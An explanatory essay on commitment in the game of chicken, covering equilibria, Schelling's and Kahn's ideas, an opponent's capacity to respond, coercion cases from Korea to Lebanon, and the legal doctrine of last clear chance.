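# Commitment in the game of chicken when the opponent may be unable to swerve

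## The game of chicken and why commitment can win it

Chicken is a game studied in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or keep going. If only one swerves, that driver is the "chicken" and the other wins. If neither swerves, they crash, which both consider the worst outcome. Economists and political scientists use the game to model labour disputes, trade quarrels and especially nuclear crises. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove and use it to model animals competing for territory or food.

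In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell likened the "brinkmanship" of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, to a sport "practised by some youthful degenerates". Two drivers start fast cars towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on the white line. Russell blamed both players for playing at all. Strategists of the period looked for ways to win, and their best-known advice was that a driver should throw away her steering wheel in full view of the other driver, who then has to swerve. This is good advice only if the other driver can still swerve, and the first driver seldom knows that for certain.

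### The payoffs and the three equilibria

The drivers are A ("she") and B ("he"). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Game theorists often write the four payoffs as letters: T (temptation) for going straight while the other swerves, R (reward) for swerving together, S (the "sucker's payoff") for swerving alone, and P (punishment) for the crash. Here T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10. Any numbers with T > R > S > P make a game of chicken. Swapping S and P in that order gives the prisoner's dilemma, in which the uncooperative choice is better whatever the other player does. In chicken, as MathWorld's *Chicken Game* points out, neither player always prefers to go straight.

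A best response is the action that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. If B swerves, A does best to go straight, because 1 is more than 0. If B goes straight, A does best to swerve, because −1 is more than −10. The same holds for B with the roles reversed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. This game has two, one where A goes straight and B swerves, and one where A swerves and B goes straight. If both swerve or both go straight, either player would gain by changing alone, so neither outcome is an equilibrium.

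The analysis so far doesn't determine what either driver should do. A common way of solving a game is to delete every action that is worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, but Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken* notes that this rules out neither swerving nor driving straight, since neither is always worse. The GameTheory.net dictionary entry *Game of Chicken* notes that each player prefers a different one of the two equilibria, and that both are Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player can do better without the other doing worse.

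There is also a third equilibrium, in which both drivers are unpredictable. Let p be the chance that B goes straight. If A goes straight, she gets −10 with chance p and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − 11p. If she swerves, she gets −1 with chance p and 0 otherwise, which averages −p. She is indifferent when

1 − 11p = −p, so p = 1/10.

In general, p = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)), which here is 1 / (1 + 9) = 1/10. The game is symmetric, so A must also go straight with chance 1/10 to make B indifferent. These two mixed strategies form the game's mixed equilibrium. Both drivers swerve in 81 cases out of 100, A wins in 9, B wins in 9, and they crash in 1. Each driver's average payoff is −0.1. The drivers don't have to randomize deliberately, because p can also represent A's uncertainty about what B will do.

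The size of the crash payoff strongly affects this equilibrium, though not the other two. The GameTheory.net entry uses the same table with −100 for a crash. With that value in the formula, each driver goes straight only 1 time in 100, they crash in 1 case in 10,000, and the average payoff rises to −0.01. The drivers do better on average when the crash is worse because the prospect of it makes them both more careful.

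Even so, −0.1 is a poor result. If the drivers tossed a coin together to decide who yields, each would average 0 and they would never crash. Neither would want to go against the result, because the driver who has to swerve gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, while the other gets 1 by going straight and 0 by swerving. Without the coin, they lack a way to settle who yields. The mixed equilibrium is also sensitive to small changes in belief. If A thinks the chance that B goes straight is slightly below 1/10, she should go straight, and if she thinks it is slightly above, she should swerve. Each driver therefore has a strong interest in what the other believes.

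### What the discarded wheel does

Suppose that A pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window before B chooses, and that B sees her do it. Jason Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, describes this as changing a one-stage game into a two-stage game. A makes her move in the first stage, and the drivers play what is left of the original game in the second. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), called a step like A's a strategic move. The general method for solving such games is backward induction, which means working out the last decision first.

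B decides last. If A has thrown out her steering wheel, she will go straight, so B can swerve for −1 or go straight for −10, and he swerves. A can foresee this, so she knows that throwing out the wheel gets her 1. If she keeps it, they play the original game, where she gets 1 in one equilibrium, −1 in another and −0.1 on average in the mixed one. Throwing out the wheel is better for her than two of these equilibria and as good as the third.

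A player can gain by destroying one of her own options because B's choice depends on what he expects A to do. In an ordinary decision, removing an option can't help, since the player could always leave it unused. But while A can still swerve, B can hope that she will. Once he knows she can't, he has no reason to hold out. If he swerves, A loses nothing by having given up the option, because she would have driven straight anyway.

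B might try to prevent this by announcing that he will go straight whatever A does. If A believed him, her best response would be to swerve, and his threat would never be tested. This, too, is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which A moves first. But suppose A throws out the wheel anyway. B would now lose 10 by going straight and only 1 by swerving, so he would swerve. Game theorists call an equilibrium "subgame perfect" if every player's plan would still be worth following at every point the game could reach. B's plan fails that test, but only because he is free to abandon it.

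### Credibility, commitments and threats

A declared plan is credible when the other side has good reason to believe the speaker will carry it out. The usual test is whether carrying it out would be the speaker's best or only choice when the time came. Collins gives the example of a customer who threatens to complain about bad service. The customer gets −1 from complaining and 1 from keeping quiet, while the company gets 2 from bad service and 1 from good. The company therefore expects the customer to keep quiet and provides bad service, as it would have done without the threat.

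*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, begins with the same difficulty on a larger scale. Nobody doubts that federal troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted that American troops would defend France. Washington could say that they would. "Saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true", Schelling writes, and even a true statement may not be believed. These two problems explain the two conditions that Collins sets for a commitment. It must be irreversible, because a driver who can screw the wheel back on is in the same position as before. It must also be observable, because otherwise any driver could claim to have thrown the wheel away. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, and nobody can switch it off. The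 Soviets had planned to announce it a few days later, and by then it is too late.

A commitment, as used here, is a deliberate and irreversible removal of one's own option to swerve. It is unconditional, unlike a threat such as "If you stay in my lane, I will hit you." Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, classes threats and promises as conditional moves, though he also refers to the "commitments" they express, so usage of the term varies. In chicken, a threat alone leaves A able to swerve. If B ignores it, A must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, so she will swerve, and B knows this. Slantchev describes three ways to make a threat credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing the later payoffs, and manipulating the risk. Discarding the steering wheel is the extreme case of the first.

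The two moves also fail differently. If B ignores a threat, A can still back down with some embarrassment, but if B ignores a commitment, A crashes. Discarding the wheel is credible precisely because it leaves A unable to swerve, so she can't have the credibility without this danger.

### Kahn's driver

The most familiar version of the tactic comes from Herman Kahn, a physicist who had left the RAND Corporation and set up the Hudson Institute. In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn describes how a "skillful" teenager might play chicken. The driver gets into the car drunk and tosses whisky bottles out of the window so that everyone can see he is drunk. He wears very dark glasses, so it is obvious that he can't see much. Once the car is going fast, he takes off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. Kahn concludes that the driver has won if his opponent is watching.

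Only throwing away the steering wheel is a commitment in the strict sense. A drunk driver in dark glasses might still swerve, though he is less likely to see a reason to, or to act on it in time. Kahn calls tactics of this sort the "rationality of irrationality" in a passage reproduced in the Hudson Institute's collection of extracts from his books. He argues that there can be a rational advantage in behaving irrationally, or in being expected to.

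Kahn adds that the driver has a problem if his opponent isn't watching or has the same idea.

Suppose A has thrown out her wheel but B hasn't noticed, and he keeps playing the mixed strategy, going straight 1 time in 10. A now wins 9 times in 10 and crashes once, for an average of −0.1, the same as if she had kept the wheel. The chance of a crash has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and B's average has fallen from −0.1 to −1.9. A does worse if B was counting on the equilibrium in which she swerves, because he then goes straight and they are certain to crash.

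As for the second proviso, B has the same reasons to throw out his wheel as A has to throw out hers, and if both do it at the same moment, they get −10 each.

It would be unfair to Kahn to read the passage as a recommendation to governments. In July 1965, a sardonic review of the book in The New York Review of Books reported his view that escalation is a "competition in risk-taking", and that a side which desperately wants a settlement without any risk is likely to get a bad bargain. Similarly, a driver whom everyone knows will swerve gets −1 every time. But the review also quoted his warning that the probability of war from "chicken" being played once too often "may be very high". The mixed equilibrium supports this warning. It produces a crash in 1 game out of 100, so two drivers who keep playing have an even chance of a crash by their 69th game.

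In both of Kahn's provisos, A has done everything the theory requires, and she is in danger because of B's state. The argument for commitment depends on B swerving because −1 is better than −10. To do that, B must have seen A's wheel go and understood what it means, and he must still have a working wheel and enough road to use it. The standard argument assumes that B is a flexible player, meaning a driver who can still swerve and will do so on seeing that the other cannot.

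B may be unable to swerve. He may have thrown out his own wheel, or he may really be as drunk as Kahn's teenager wants to appear. A player who, for any reason, will go straight whatever the other does is locked. Against a locked B, only the right-hand column of the table applies, so A gets −1 if she swerves and −10 if she goes straight. Throwing away her wheel loses A nothing if B is flexible, but if B is locked, it leaves her with −10 instead of −1, a loss of 9 points.

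## What an opponent needs in order to respond

In the early 1950s Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister of Iran, was in dispute with Britain over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. British and American diplomats tried to warn him that his obstinacy could do his country irreparable damage. According to Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, Mossadegh wore pyjamas and reportedly wept, and it was unclear whether he understood the warning. Schelling compares this to threatening to beat a new puppy to death if he wets the floor. If the puppy "cannot hear you, or cannot understand you, or cannot control himself", the threat can't work, and you probably won't make it.

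Schelling's story is poor evidence about Mossadegh. Schelling had it second-hand, and a man who understood the diplomats well and had decided not to give way might have looked the same to them. But the remark about the puppy is a good start on what a threat requires of the person who receives it. All three conditions concern the recipient, who in chicken is B, and nothing A does to her own car can make B sober or give him a working wheel.

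### The chain of requirements

B must perceive the threat, understand it, control himself and have the means to turn. If B is a government or an army, the people who decide must also control the people who carry out the decision. These requirements make up B's capacity to respond, and he must still have time to use it. A failure in any of them is enough to cause a crash.

An opponent can't perceive a commitment if news of it never reaches them. Schelling allows that an East German functionary who got in the way of Western forces driving through East Germany on the Autobahn to West Berlin might be someone who "really did not get the word".

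Schelling uses the Korean War as an example of a failure of understanding. In 1950 China tried seriously to warn the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea. The Americans kept advancing towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, with their forces dangerously extended. Schelling is sure that they did not understand the warnings, because he thinks they would never have exposed themselves like that if they had. He can't say whether the message failed to reach them, made no sense to them, or seemed incredible. A driver watching an opponent through a windscreen has less evidence than an analyst with the records, and so is unlikely to know which of these failures has occurred.

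A person can lose control over the decision through drink or panic, and a government can lack control because the people whom a threat frightens are not the people who decide. Schelling calls Hitler "uncoercible" and says that some of his generals could be coerced, but they lacked the organization and skill to remove him, and their plot failed. Hitler was unwilling to yield, while Germany, considered as a single player, was unable to make the decision that some of its generals wanted.

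The troops on Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese mainland, had no means to swerve. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of the Chinese Nationalists, had placed many of his best soldiers there, and evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult. If the Communists had attacked, the garrison would have had to fight, however clearly it understood the danger and however much it wanted to leave. Chiang had arranged this on purpose, which Schelling considers shrewd, but the soldiers would have been just as unable to leave if it had happened by accident.

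Finally, a government may decide to stop but be unable to make its forces stop. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilize if the country came under armed attack, whether or not the government ordered it, and to treat any order to stop as false. Switzerland had issued a similar order to every soldier in April 1940. Schelling thinks both were meant mainly for discipline and morale. But they would also have made it hard for a government that wanted to give in to convince its own army that an order to stop was real.

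American planners met the same difficulty with their nuclear bombers. Slantchev describes how the United States kept many of them in the air at all times, ready to fly to their targets in a crisis. If the crisis ended but the recall message failed to arrive, they would start the war anyway. The planners decided to send the bombers only as far as holding points outside Soviet territory. The crews would fly home from there unless they received an explicit order to attack, so a breakdown in communications would make them turn back.

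Small doubts about each requirement add up to a large doubt about whether B will swerve. Suppose A thinks that each of the five requirements has a 95 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance that B meets all of them is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so he will drive on about 23 times in 100. The true chance that he drives on may well be lower, because failures tend to occur together, as when a drunk driver sees, thinks and steers badly.

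### Why credibility is not enough

A can make her commitment to drive straight more credible by throwing away her steering wheel, but this does not change B's capacity to swerve.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling imagines that the United States publishes a code of etiquette for the Soviet bloc and threatens general war over every minor infraction. He argues that arranging to be bound by the threat wouldn't even be crazy if the Soviets believed it and the Americans were sure that the Soviets understood the consequences and "would have control over themselves". He spends many pages on how to make threats believable, but far fewer on how anyone could become sure of an opponent's understanding and self-control.

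Making the crash worse doesn't help either. Suppose each driver gets −100 in a crash instead of −10. A flexible driver who has seen that A's wheel is gone now does 99 points better by swerving, instead of 9. A helpless driver, one who is locked without having chosen it, can't respond to the extra incentive. He goes straight, and both he and A get −100.

### Drivers who can swerve and don't

To A, a B who can't swerve looks much like several kinds of B who can. The differences matter because each kind of B who can swerve would respond to something different.

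An unwilling driver is able to swerve but would rather not. Strategists call this resolve. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, report that some scholars define resolve as the greatest risk of a breakdown in bargaining that a side will accept, while others define it as a willingness to endure costs. With the original payoffs, B goes straight as long as the chance that A will too is below 1/10. If he hated giving way so much that swerving alone meant a loss of 5 instead of 1, he would go straight as long as that chance was below 1/6. His resolve would be higher, but if the loss from a crash rose to 100, he would still swerve once the chance passed 1/96.

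Once B has seen A throw away the steering wheel, the chance that A will drive straight is 1, and B swerves in every one of these cases. So ordinary resolve doesn't defeat a commitment. B would knowingly drive on only if he thought swerving was worse than crashing. If his payoff is -20 for swerving alone and -10 for a crash, his payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken. He is locked into driving straight but can still steer, so a worse crash or a smaller demand might make him swerve, which neither could do if his steering had failed.

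A disbelieving driver would swerve if he were convinced, but he thinks that A has a spare wheel under the seat. Slantchev's example is an American president who says that Congress has tied his hands. A foreign leader who is used to totalitarian government may refuse to believe that a legislature can do this. If the constraint is real, the president still can't back down, and the two sides collide. A disbelieving opponent needs better proof, which wouldn't help one who already believes but can't swerve.

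Even a driver who can swerve and believes that A will go straight has no reason to swerve if he expects to be hit whatever he does. A threat has to include an assurance as well as a penalty. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also means that the speaker won't shoot if the other person stops. Schelling sometimes relied on the vague prospect of his anger to keep a child in line. This stopped working when another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already", because the first child then had nothing to gain by behaving.

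Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, makes this the basis of a theory of why coercion fails. He argues that even a severe and highly credible threat can fail if the target doesn't trust the assurance. The "assurance dilemma" is that steps that make a threat more credible tend to make the assurance less credible. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book on the subject, lists several reasons a target might expect punishment after giving in. It may face several demands backed by the same penalty, so meeting one brings no relief. It may face several opponents, one of whom will punish it anyway. Or conceding may reveal something that invites further threats.

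A stronger threat can produce less compliance. Suppose that the target loses 1 if it gives in, loses 10 if it is punished, and gains 1 if it defies the threat and escapes punishment. At first it expects a 50 per cent chance of punishment if it defies and a 10 per cent chance if it gives in. Defiance is worth −4.5 on average and giving in is worth −2, so it gives in. The threatening side then masses more forces and brings in angrier allies. The chance of punishment rises to 80 per cent for defiance and to 70 per cent for giving in, because the allies may attack regardless. Defiance is now worth −7.8 and giving in −8, so the target defies, even though the threat is more credible and more frightening than before.

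Pauly studies four countries that were under pressure over nuclear weapons. South Africa's leaders thought that giving up their programme would not ease sanctions, because other governments were also punishing them for apartheid. Iraq destroyed its programme after the Gulf War and admitted inspectors, but never gave a complete account of what it had done. Its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq was able to comply, since it had already done most of what its opponents wanted.

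Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, after the United States and Britain worked to convince Muammar Qaddafi that they would not attack him. They privately showed him how much they already knew about his nuclear purchases, so that he would reveal nothing new by admitting to them. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him, so he had reason to be suspicious.

The evidence from Iran is more mixed. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003 after the invasion of Iraq, when nobody was trying to reassure it. Pauly answers that Iran's concessions were partial, that the programme moved underground, and that its leaders then sought assurances. This is reasonable, but it suggests that a sufficiently frightening threat can win some concessions with very little assurance. Four cases can't settle how much assurance is needed, but they do show that a target's defiance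 is weak evidence that it is unable to comply.

### Why demands for action are more exposed

Throwing away the steering wheel is a compellent threat, one intended to make someone change what they are doing, whereas a deterrent threat is intended to keep someone from starting something. Schelling introduced the word "compellence", and his account of how it differs from deterrence explains why a target's inability to comply usually matters more to compellence.

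The simplest difference between deterrence and compellence is in what the target has to do. To deter, Schelling writes, one digs in or lays a minefield and waits. The opponent complies by doing nothing, so even a driver who has fainted in a parked car complies by staying out of the minefield in front of him. But if the same driver is in a moving car, heading for someone who has no steering wheel, he has to notice the other car, realize that it can't swerve, and steer away in time.

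The opponent also needs to work out what is being demanded. "Stop where you are" is clear enough, but "Go back" leaves open how far. A trip-wire shows roughly where the forbidden ground begins, whereas an opponent facing an advancing army can't tell from the advance where he must retreat to. In chicken the demand is unusually plain because B only has to leave the lane, but a government may see a threat, believe it, be able to comply, and still guess wrong about what will satisfy the other side.

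Unlike a deterrent threat, which can stand indefinitely, a compellent threat needs a deadline, or the opponent can ignore it. Schelling writes, "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." The threatening side's own schedule may also not fit the time given for compliance. He points out that it would be useless to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month, or to plan a six-week bombing campaign in North Vietnam that will end when the Vietcong have been quiet for six months.

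Complying with a demand for action can also be humiliating. A country that stays behind a line can say it never meant to cross it, but the Soviet Union couldn't claim it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. The humiliation makes a target that can comply less willing to do so. Demands for action therefore meet with more refusal as well as more inability than demands for restraint, and the two become harder to tell apart.

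Schelling's comparison of Cuba with Vietnam shows why it matters to know what the target can do. In October 1962 the American government knew what it wanted from the Soviet Union, knew the Soviets could do it, and had a fair idea of how quickly. When it bombed North Vietnam in 1965 to weaken the Vietcong insurgency in the South, it probably didn't know how much control the North had over the insurgents. Schelling adds that the North Vietnamese may not have known either, in which case the Americans could not have found out even if the North had answered honestly.

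When the threatening side doesn't know which actions would work, it may demand a result and leave the method to the target. Schelling's examples include a father who demands better school grades and a donor who tells a poor country to eliminate corruption. The country "may try to comply and fail" or, with luck, succeed without trying, so its performance is weak evidence of its willingness. Compliance is easier to judge when the demand is for a particular action, but such a demand is only useful if the action would produce the result.

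Deterrence can be dangerous against a helpless opponent, even though the opponent only has to do nothing. A government can comply only if thousands of armed people all do nothing, including the drunken soldiers whom Schelling imagines wandering across a border. In an address on 22 October 1962, President Kennedy said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". This was a deterrent threat, and Moscow could comply by not launching, but it also covered a missile launched without Soviet leaders' orders. Schelling considered the possibility that a single nuclear explosion, perhaps one that the leadership had not fully planned, would set off a general war whatever either government had announced beforehand.

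Schelling points out that a demand to stop something already under way has much of the character of compellence, because the target has to change its behaviour and somebody must set a deadline. It may still sound like deterrence, since the threatening side only wants the activity to end. A government makes such a demand when it tells a neighbouring state to stop an armed group from raiding across the border.

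### Pressing weak states to suppress armed groups

*Triadic Coercion* (Pearlman and Atzili, 2018) examines threats and attacks against a state that are meant to make it act against an armed group on its territory. The book extends the argument of their 2012 article on why the results of such pressure vary so much. It covers seventy years of Israeli policy towards every state on Israel's borders and towards the Palestinian Authority, with brief discussions of India's conflict with Pakistan over Kashmiri separatists and Turkey's struggle with the Kurdistan Workers' Party.

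Pearlman and Atzili argue that when a state coerces a host government to act against a group, the government has to be fairly strong. It must be united enough to recognize that the country has an interest in avoiding attack, competent enough to plan measures against the group, and have enough domestic authority to carry them out when they are unpopular. More military force from the coercing state won't supply these things if the government lacks them.

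Pearlman and Atzili's clearest case is Egypt. In the decade after 1949, Palestinians crossed into Israel from territory under Egyptian control and sometimes attacked soldiers or civilians. Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets, but this achieved little in the early 1950s under King Farouk or the Free Officers who overthrew him. According to Pearlman and Atzili, both regimes wanted to prevent the raids, but neither had the police power, or the authority over people in the Gaza Strip, to do it. After the Suez War of 1956, Gamal Abdel Nasser's political standing rose, and his domestic reforms strengthened the regime further. Egypt then took measures along the border, especially around Gaza, that Pearlman and Atzili credit with preventing attacks from its territory.

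This is only suggestive evidence about capacity, because the war changed two things at once. It left Nasser with a stronger regime, and it showed him that he couldn't win against Israel, which gave him more reason to keep armed groups from dragging him into a fight. Pearlman and Atzili mention both changes. The case supports their argument about weakness only if the earlier regimes wanted to stop the raids. Someone who doubts that could conclude that the government became more willing to stop them, rather than more able.

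Israel was militarily much stronger than Lebanon, but its pressure on the Lebanese state failed. It went to war in July 2006 after Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, abducted Israeli soldiers. Israel bombed Lebanon heavily and demanded that the state "take responsibility" for the group. On 9 August Dan Halutz, the Israeli chief of staff, proposed to the cabinet that Israel cut Lebanon's electricity and fuel in stages, from 10 per cent up to 100. When a minister asked whether the government in Beirut could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly replied that this "is not my business".

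The question mattered to his plan, which would have made the threat more severe in graded steps. The plan depended throughout on Lebanese authorities' ability to coerce Hezbollah, which he declined to consider. Pearlman and Atzili found no sign that the Israeli command had seriously analyzed whether they could. They attribute this to strategic culture, meaning inherited beliefs about the use of force that leaders treat as right in themselves. The war killed 165 Israelis. Hezbollah's attacks had killed about four a year in the six years before it, and at that rate it would have taken some forty years to reach the same total, though Pearlman and Atzili acknowledge that the rate might have changed.

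One episode in the war looks more like Pauly's problem than like weakness. Nabih Berri, the speaker of the Lebanese parliament, led Amal, a Shiite rival to Hezbollah. He reportedly sent Israel a secret message promising that Amal would stay neutral as long as Israel didn't attack it. Israel attacked Amal on 14 July. Whether or not Berri would have kept his promise, observers would not have learned from this that cooperating was beneficial.

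Regime strength may also be too broad a measure. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) offers a model based on vulnerability, resilience and leverage. Its example of failure is again Lebanon, which Israel tried to coerce into restraining Hezbollah in the 1990s. Its examples of success are Nazi Germany's manipulation of Britain and France into coercing Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Soviet Union's pressure on the United States to coerce Israel in 1973. In both successes, the states under pressure were great powers with influence over a smaller state. A government could be strong at home in most respects and still have too little influence over one well-armed group to meet a demand to restrain it.

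The side making the demand can't easily tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to stop the raids. The raids continue in either case, and either government has a reason to say it can't stop them. Researchers have a similar problem. If they call a regime weak because it failed to suppress the group, then the claim that pressure fails against weak regimes is true by definition. They have to measure strength by something else, such as policing power before the pressure began.

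Even then, some governments won't fit either description. A government might be able to send its army against the group but expect the army to split and the government to fall. Pearlman and Atzili would count its lack of domestic authority as weakness. One could equally say that it can act but finds the consequences too severe, like a driver who can turn the wheel but knows there is a ravine beside the road. The distinction matters if the other side can change those consequences, for example by helping the government survive the attempt.

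In principle, raising the penalty for refusing would also show whether a government is unwilling or unable to comply, because an unwilling one should give way at some point and an unable one never will. Bombing is a bad test because it can damage the government's ability to comply, which is what the test is supposed to reveal. Cutting off Lebanon's electricity and fuel would have given its government a stronger reason to act against Hezbollah but, very probably, less ability to do so.

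## Who still has a chance to avert the collision

In 1842 the Court of Exchequer in London heard an appeal about a donkey that couldn't get out of a waggon's way. According to the law report reproduced in Whitney's teaching brief *Davies v. Mann*, the donkey's owner had fettered its forefeet and left it to graze on a public highway about eight yards wide. The waggon, drawn by three horses, came down a slight slope at what a witness called a "smartish pace", knocked the donkey down and ran over it. The driver was walking some distance behind his horses.

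A jury awarded the owner 40 shillings, and the defendant asked for a new trial. His lawyer argued that it was illegal to leave a fettered donkey on the road, and that when both sides are at fault for an accident, neither can recover anything. He relied on *Butterfield v. Forrester*, which the Court of King's Bench had decided in 1809. There, a man repairing his house had put a pole across part of a road, and a rider who had just left a public house rode into it. The rider lost because he had been going too fast while there was still enough light to see the pole from a hundred yards away.

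The Exchequer judges upheld the verdict for the donkey's owner. Even if the donkey should not have been there, they reasoned, the driver had to go at a pace likely to prevent harm. Otherwise a man could justify driving over someone who had fallen asleep in the road.

The two decisions are more consistent than the defendant's lawyer suggested. Neither the pole nor the donkey could move, but the rider could have avoided the pole and the waggon driver could have avoided the donkey. In each case the loss fell on the party who could still have prevented the accident when the other no longer could. Lawyers came to say that this party had the "last clear chance."

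### Helpless and inattentive plaintiffs

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American accident law, applies the last clear chance doctrine to careless plaintiffs who are either helpless, meaning they can no longer escape however careful they now are, or inattentive, meaning they could still escape if they looked up. In *Zeni v. Anderson* (1976), Justice Williams of the Michigan Supreme Court praised the Restatement's approach as a clear statement of the law.

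A defendant is liable to a helpless plaintiff if she knew of his danger or would have discovered it by keeping a proper lookout. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1979) explained that an inattentive plaintiff can recover only if the defendant actually discovered him, and realized or should have realized that he wasn't paying attention, while she could still avoid the harm. The law review note *Negligence Application of the Last Clear Chance Doctrine to Inattentive Defendants* describes a minority of American states that made a defendant liable only if she had actually discovered the danger.

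Real accidents don't always fit these classes. Eleanor Zeni, a nurse in Michigan, was walking to work along a snowy road with her back to the traffic when a student's car hit her. A witness said that the car was too close to the kerb, its windscreen was clouded, and he could tell it was going to hit her. Zeni could presumably have stepped aside if she had known about the car, but her injuries left her with no memory of the walk, so nobody could find out whether she had known about it. The jury awarded her $30,000, and the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the award.

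The chance also has to be "clear", which depends partly on how much time there is to act. In *Kenison v. Schaeffer* (1980), Judge Richmond of the Arizona Court of Appeals considered a collision between a motorist with a green light and a deputy sheriff who had entered the junction on red with his siren on. An expert testified that the motorist could last have avoided the crash 1.9 seconds before the impact, and that the deputy could have avoided it for another three-quarters of a second. Richmond held that the deputy's last chance wasn't a clear one, because the doctrine requires enough time to think, appreciate the situation and act.

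A second judge, Matthew Borowiec, agreed with the result but objected to treating the motorist as helpless. In his view, a plaintiff who fails to pay attention until it is too late is still inattentive. Otherwise almost every inattentive plaintiff would become helpless just before the crash, and the law wouldn't need two rules. This makes sense as a way of allocating blame, but it matters less to an oncoming driver, who will hit the plaintiff either way once he has no time to react. If he was inattentive, though, she might have alerted him earlier by sounding her horn.

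### From blame to strategy

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling applies the legal doctrine of last clear chance outside the courtroom. Early in the approach to an accident, either party can prevent it, and at the end neither can. In between, there is very likely a period when only one of them can, and the law holds that party responsible. Schelling observes that when both sides abhor a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges matters as it wants them and leaves its opponent the last clear chance to prevent the collision.

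When A throws away her steering wheel, she deliberately makes herself like the donkey, unable to get out of the way, and hopes that B will behave like a careful waggon driver. A court can make B pay for a collision he should have prevented, but that won't protect A from the crash if she has misjudged him.

Schelling's ancient example is Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian. When Xenophon expected an attack he hadn't sought, he placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine. They couldn't retreat, so it was up to the enemy to attack or withdraw. When he had to charge an enemy-held hill, he left the enemy a way to escape. In both cases he made sure the enemy could leave. If he had trapped them on the hill, they would have had to fight however frightened they were.

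The tactic therefore requires A to give up her own chance to avert the collision while B still has his. If B has already lost his chance, nobody can prevent the crash.

### How late is too late

Suppose both cars are working, and A needs *a* seconds to avoid a collision while B needs *b* seconds. If *a* is greater than *b*, A loses her chance before B does. Between *a* and *b* seconds before the impact, only B can prevent it. If *a* is smaller than *b*, A can't commit herself merely by driving on, because B will lose his chance while she still has hers.

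Schelling illustrates this difficulty with a parked car. If B has parked in A's way, A can try to make him move by driving at him so fast that she can't stop. But if starting a car takes longer than stopping one, then by the time A can no longer stop, B no longer has time to start his engine and clear the road.

Throwing away the steering wheel gives A more control over the timing, since she chooses when to give up her chance to swerve. If *r* seconds remain before the collision when she throws it, B can still avert the collision only if *r* is at least *b*, the time he needs to notice the wheel, understand what it means, and steer out of the lane.

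Two cars are 600 metres apart, driving towards each other at 30 metres a second each. They close at 60 metres a second, so they will meet in 10 seconds. B needs 5 seconds to respond.

| A throws out the wheel after | Distance between the cars | Time left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 360 metres | 6 seconds | B can swerve with a second to spare |
| 5 seconds | 300 metres | 5 seconds | B can only just swerve |
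| 6 seconds | 240 metres | 4 seconds | B can't respond in time |

A can win the game by throwing out her steering wheel after 4 seconds, while B still has time to swerve in response. Doing so after 6 seconds is just as visible and irreversible, but even if B understands what it means, it will be too late for him to respond, so the cars will crash unless he happens to swerve anyway.

A is unlikely to know B's reaction time exactly. If she knows only that he needs between 3 and 7 seconds, with every value equally likely, throwing the wheel out after 4 seconds gives him only a 75% chance of having enough time. To be sure he has enough, she has to throw it out within the first 3 seconds. Acting earlier gives B more time, but it also leaves A unable to save herself for longer. Richmond's requirement of a clear chance is good advice here too. If A throws the wheel out with 5.1 seconds left, B technically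 has a chance, but she would be foolish to stake her life on the extra tenth of a second.

A driver can also approach slowly and nudge the other car's fender, crushing a few lights and cracking some paint. Schelling points out that this avoids the danger that the other driver won't see her coming or start his engine in time. If he doesn't move, she can stop and limit the damage, but being able to stop makes her approach less convincing than one she can't control.

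### Bulldozers, trains and ships

Protesters have used the same principle against heavy machinery. In a footnote, Schelling explains how Gandhi's followers could stop trains by lying on the tracks, and how American civil rights protesters stopped trucks and bulldozers at construction sites. If a bulldozer can stop more quickly than a man lying in front of it can get out of the way, the threat becomes what Schelling calls "fully credible" at the moment when only the operator can prevent bloodshed.

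The protester can commit himself without chains by choosing a posture that is slow to leave, just as a driver can commit himself by removing his steering wheel. If the protester needs 3 seconds to get up and clear the blade, and the operator needs 1 second to stop, then from 3 seconds before contact until 1 second before it, only the operator can save him.

The argument works less well for the trains. A train at full speed takes much longer to stop than a healthy person takes to get off the track, so the driver passes his last chance to stop while the protester can still get up. A driver who expected the protester to lose his nerve might keep going. Lying down could still stop a slow-moving train, or one whose driver believed the protester would stay whatever happened, but in the second case the driver would be stopping because of the protester's reputation for determination. The tactic also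 doesn't protect anyone from an operator who isn't keeping a proper lookout.

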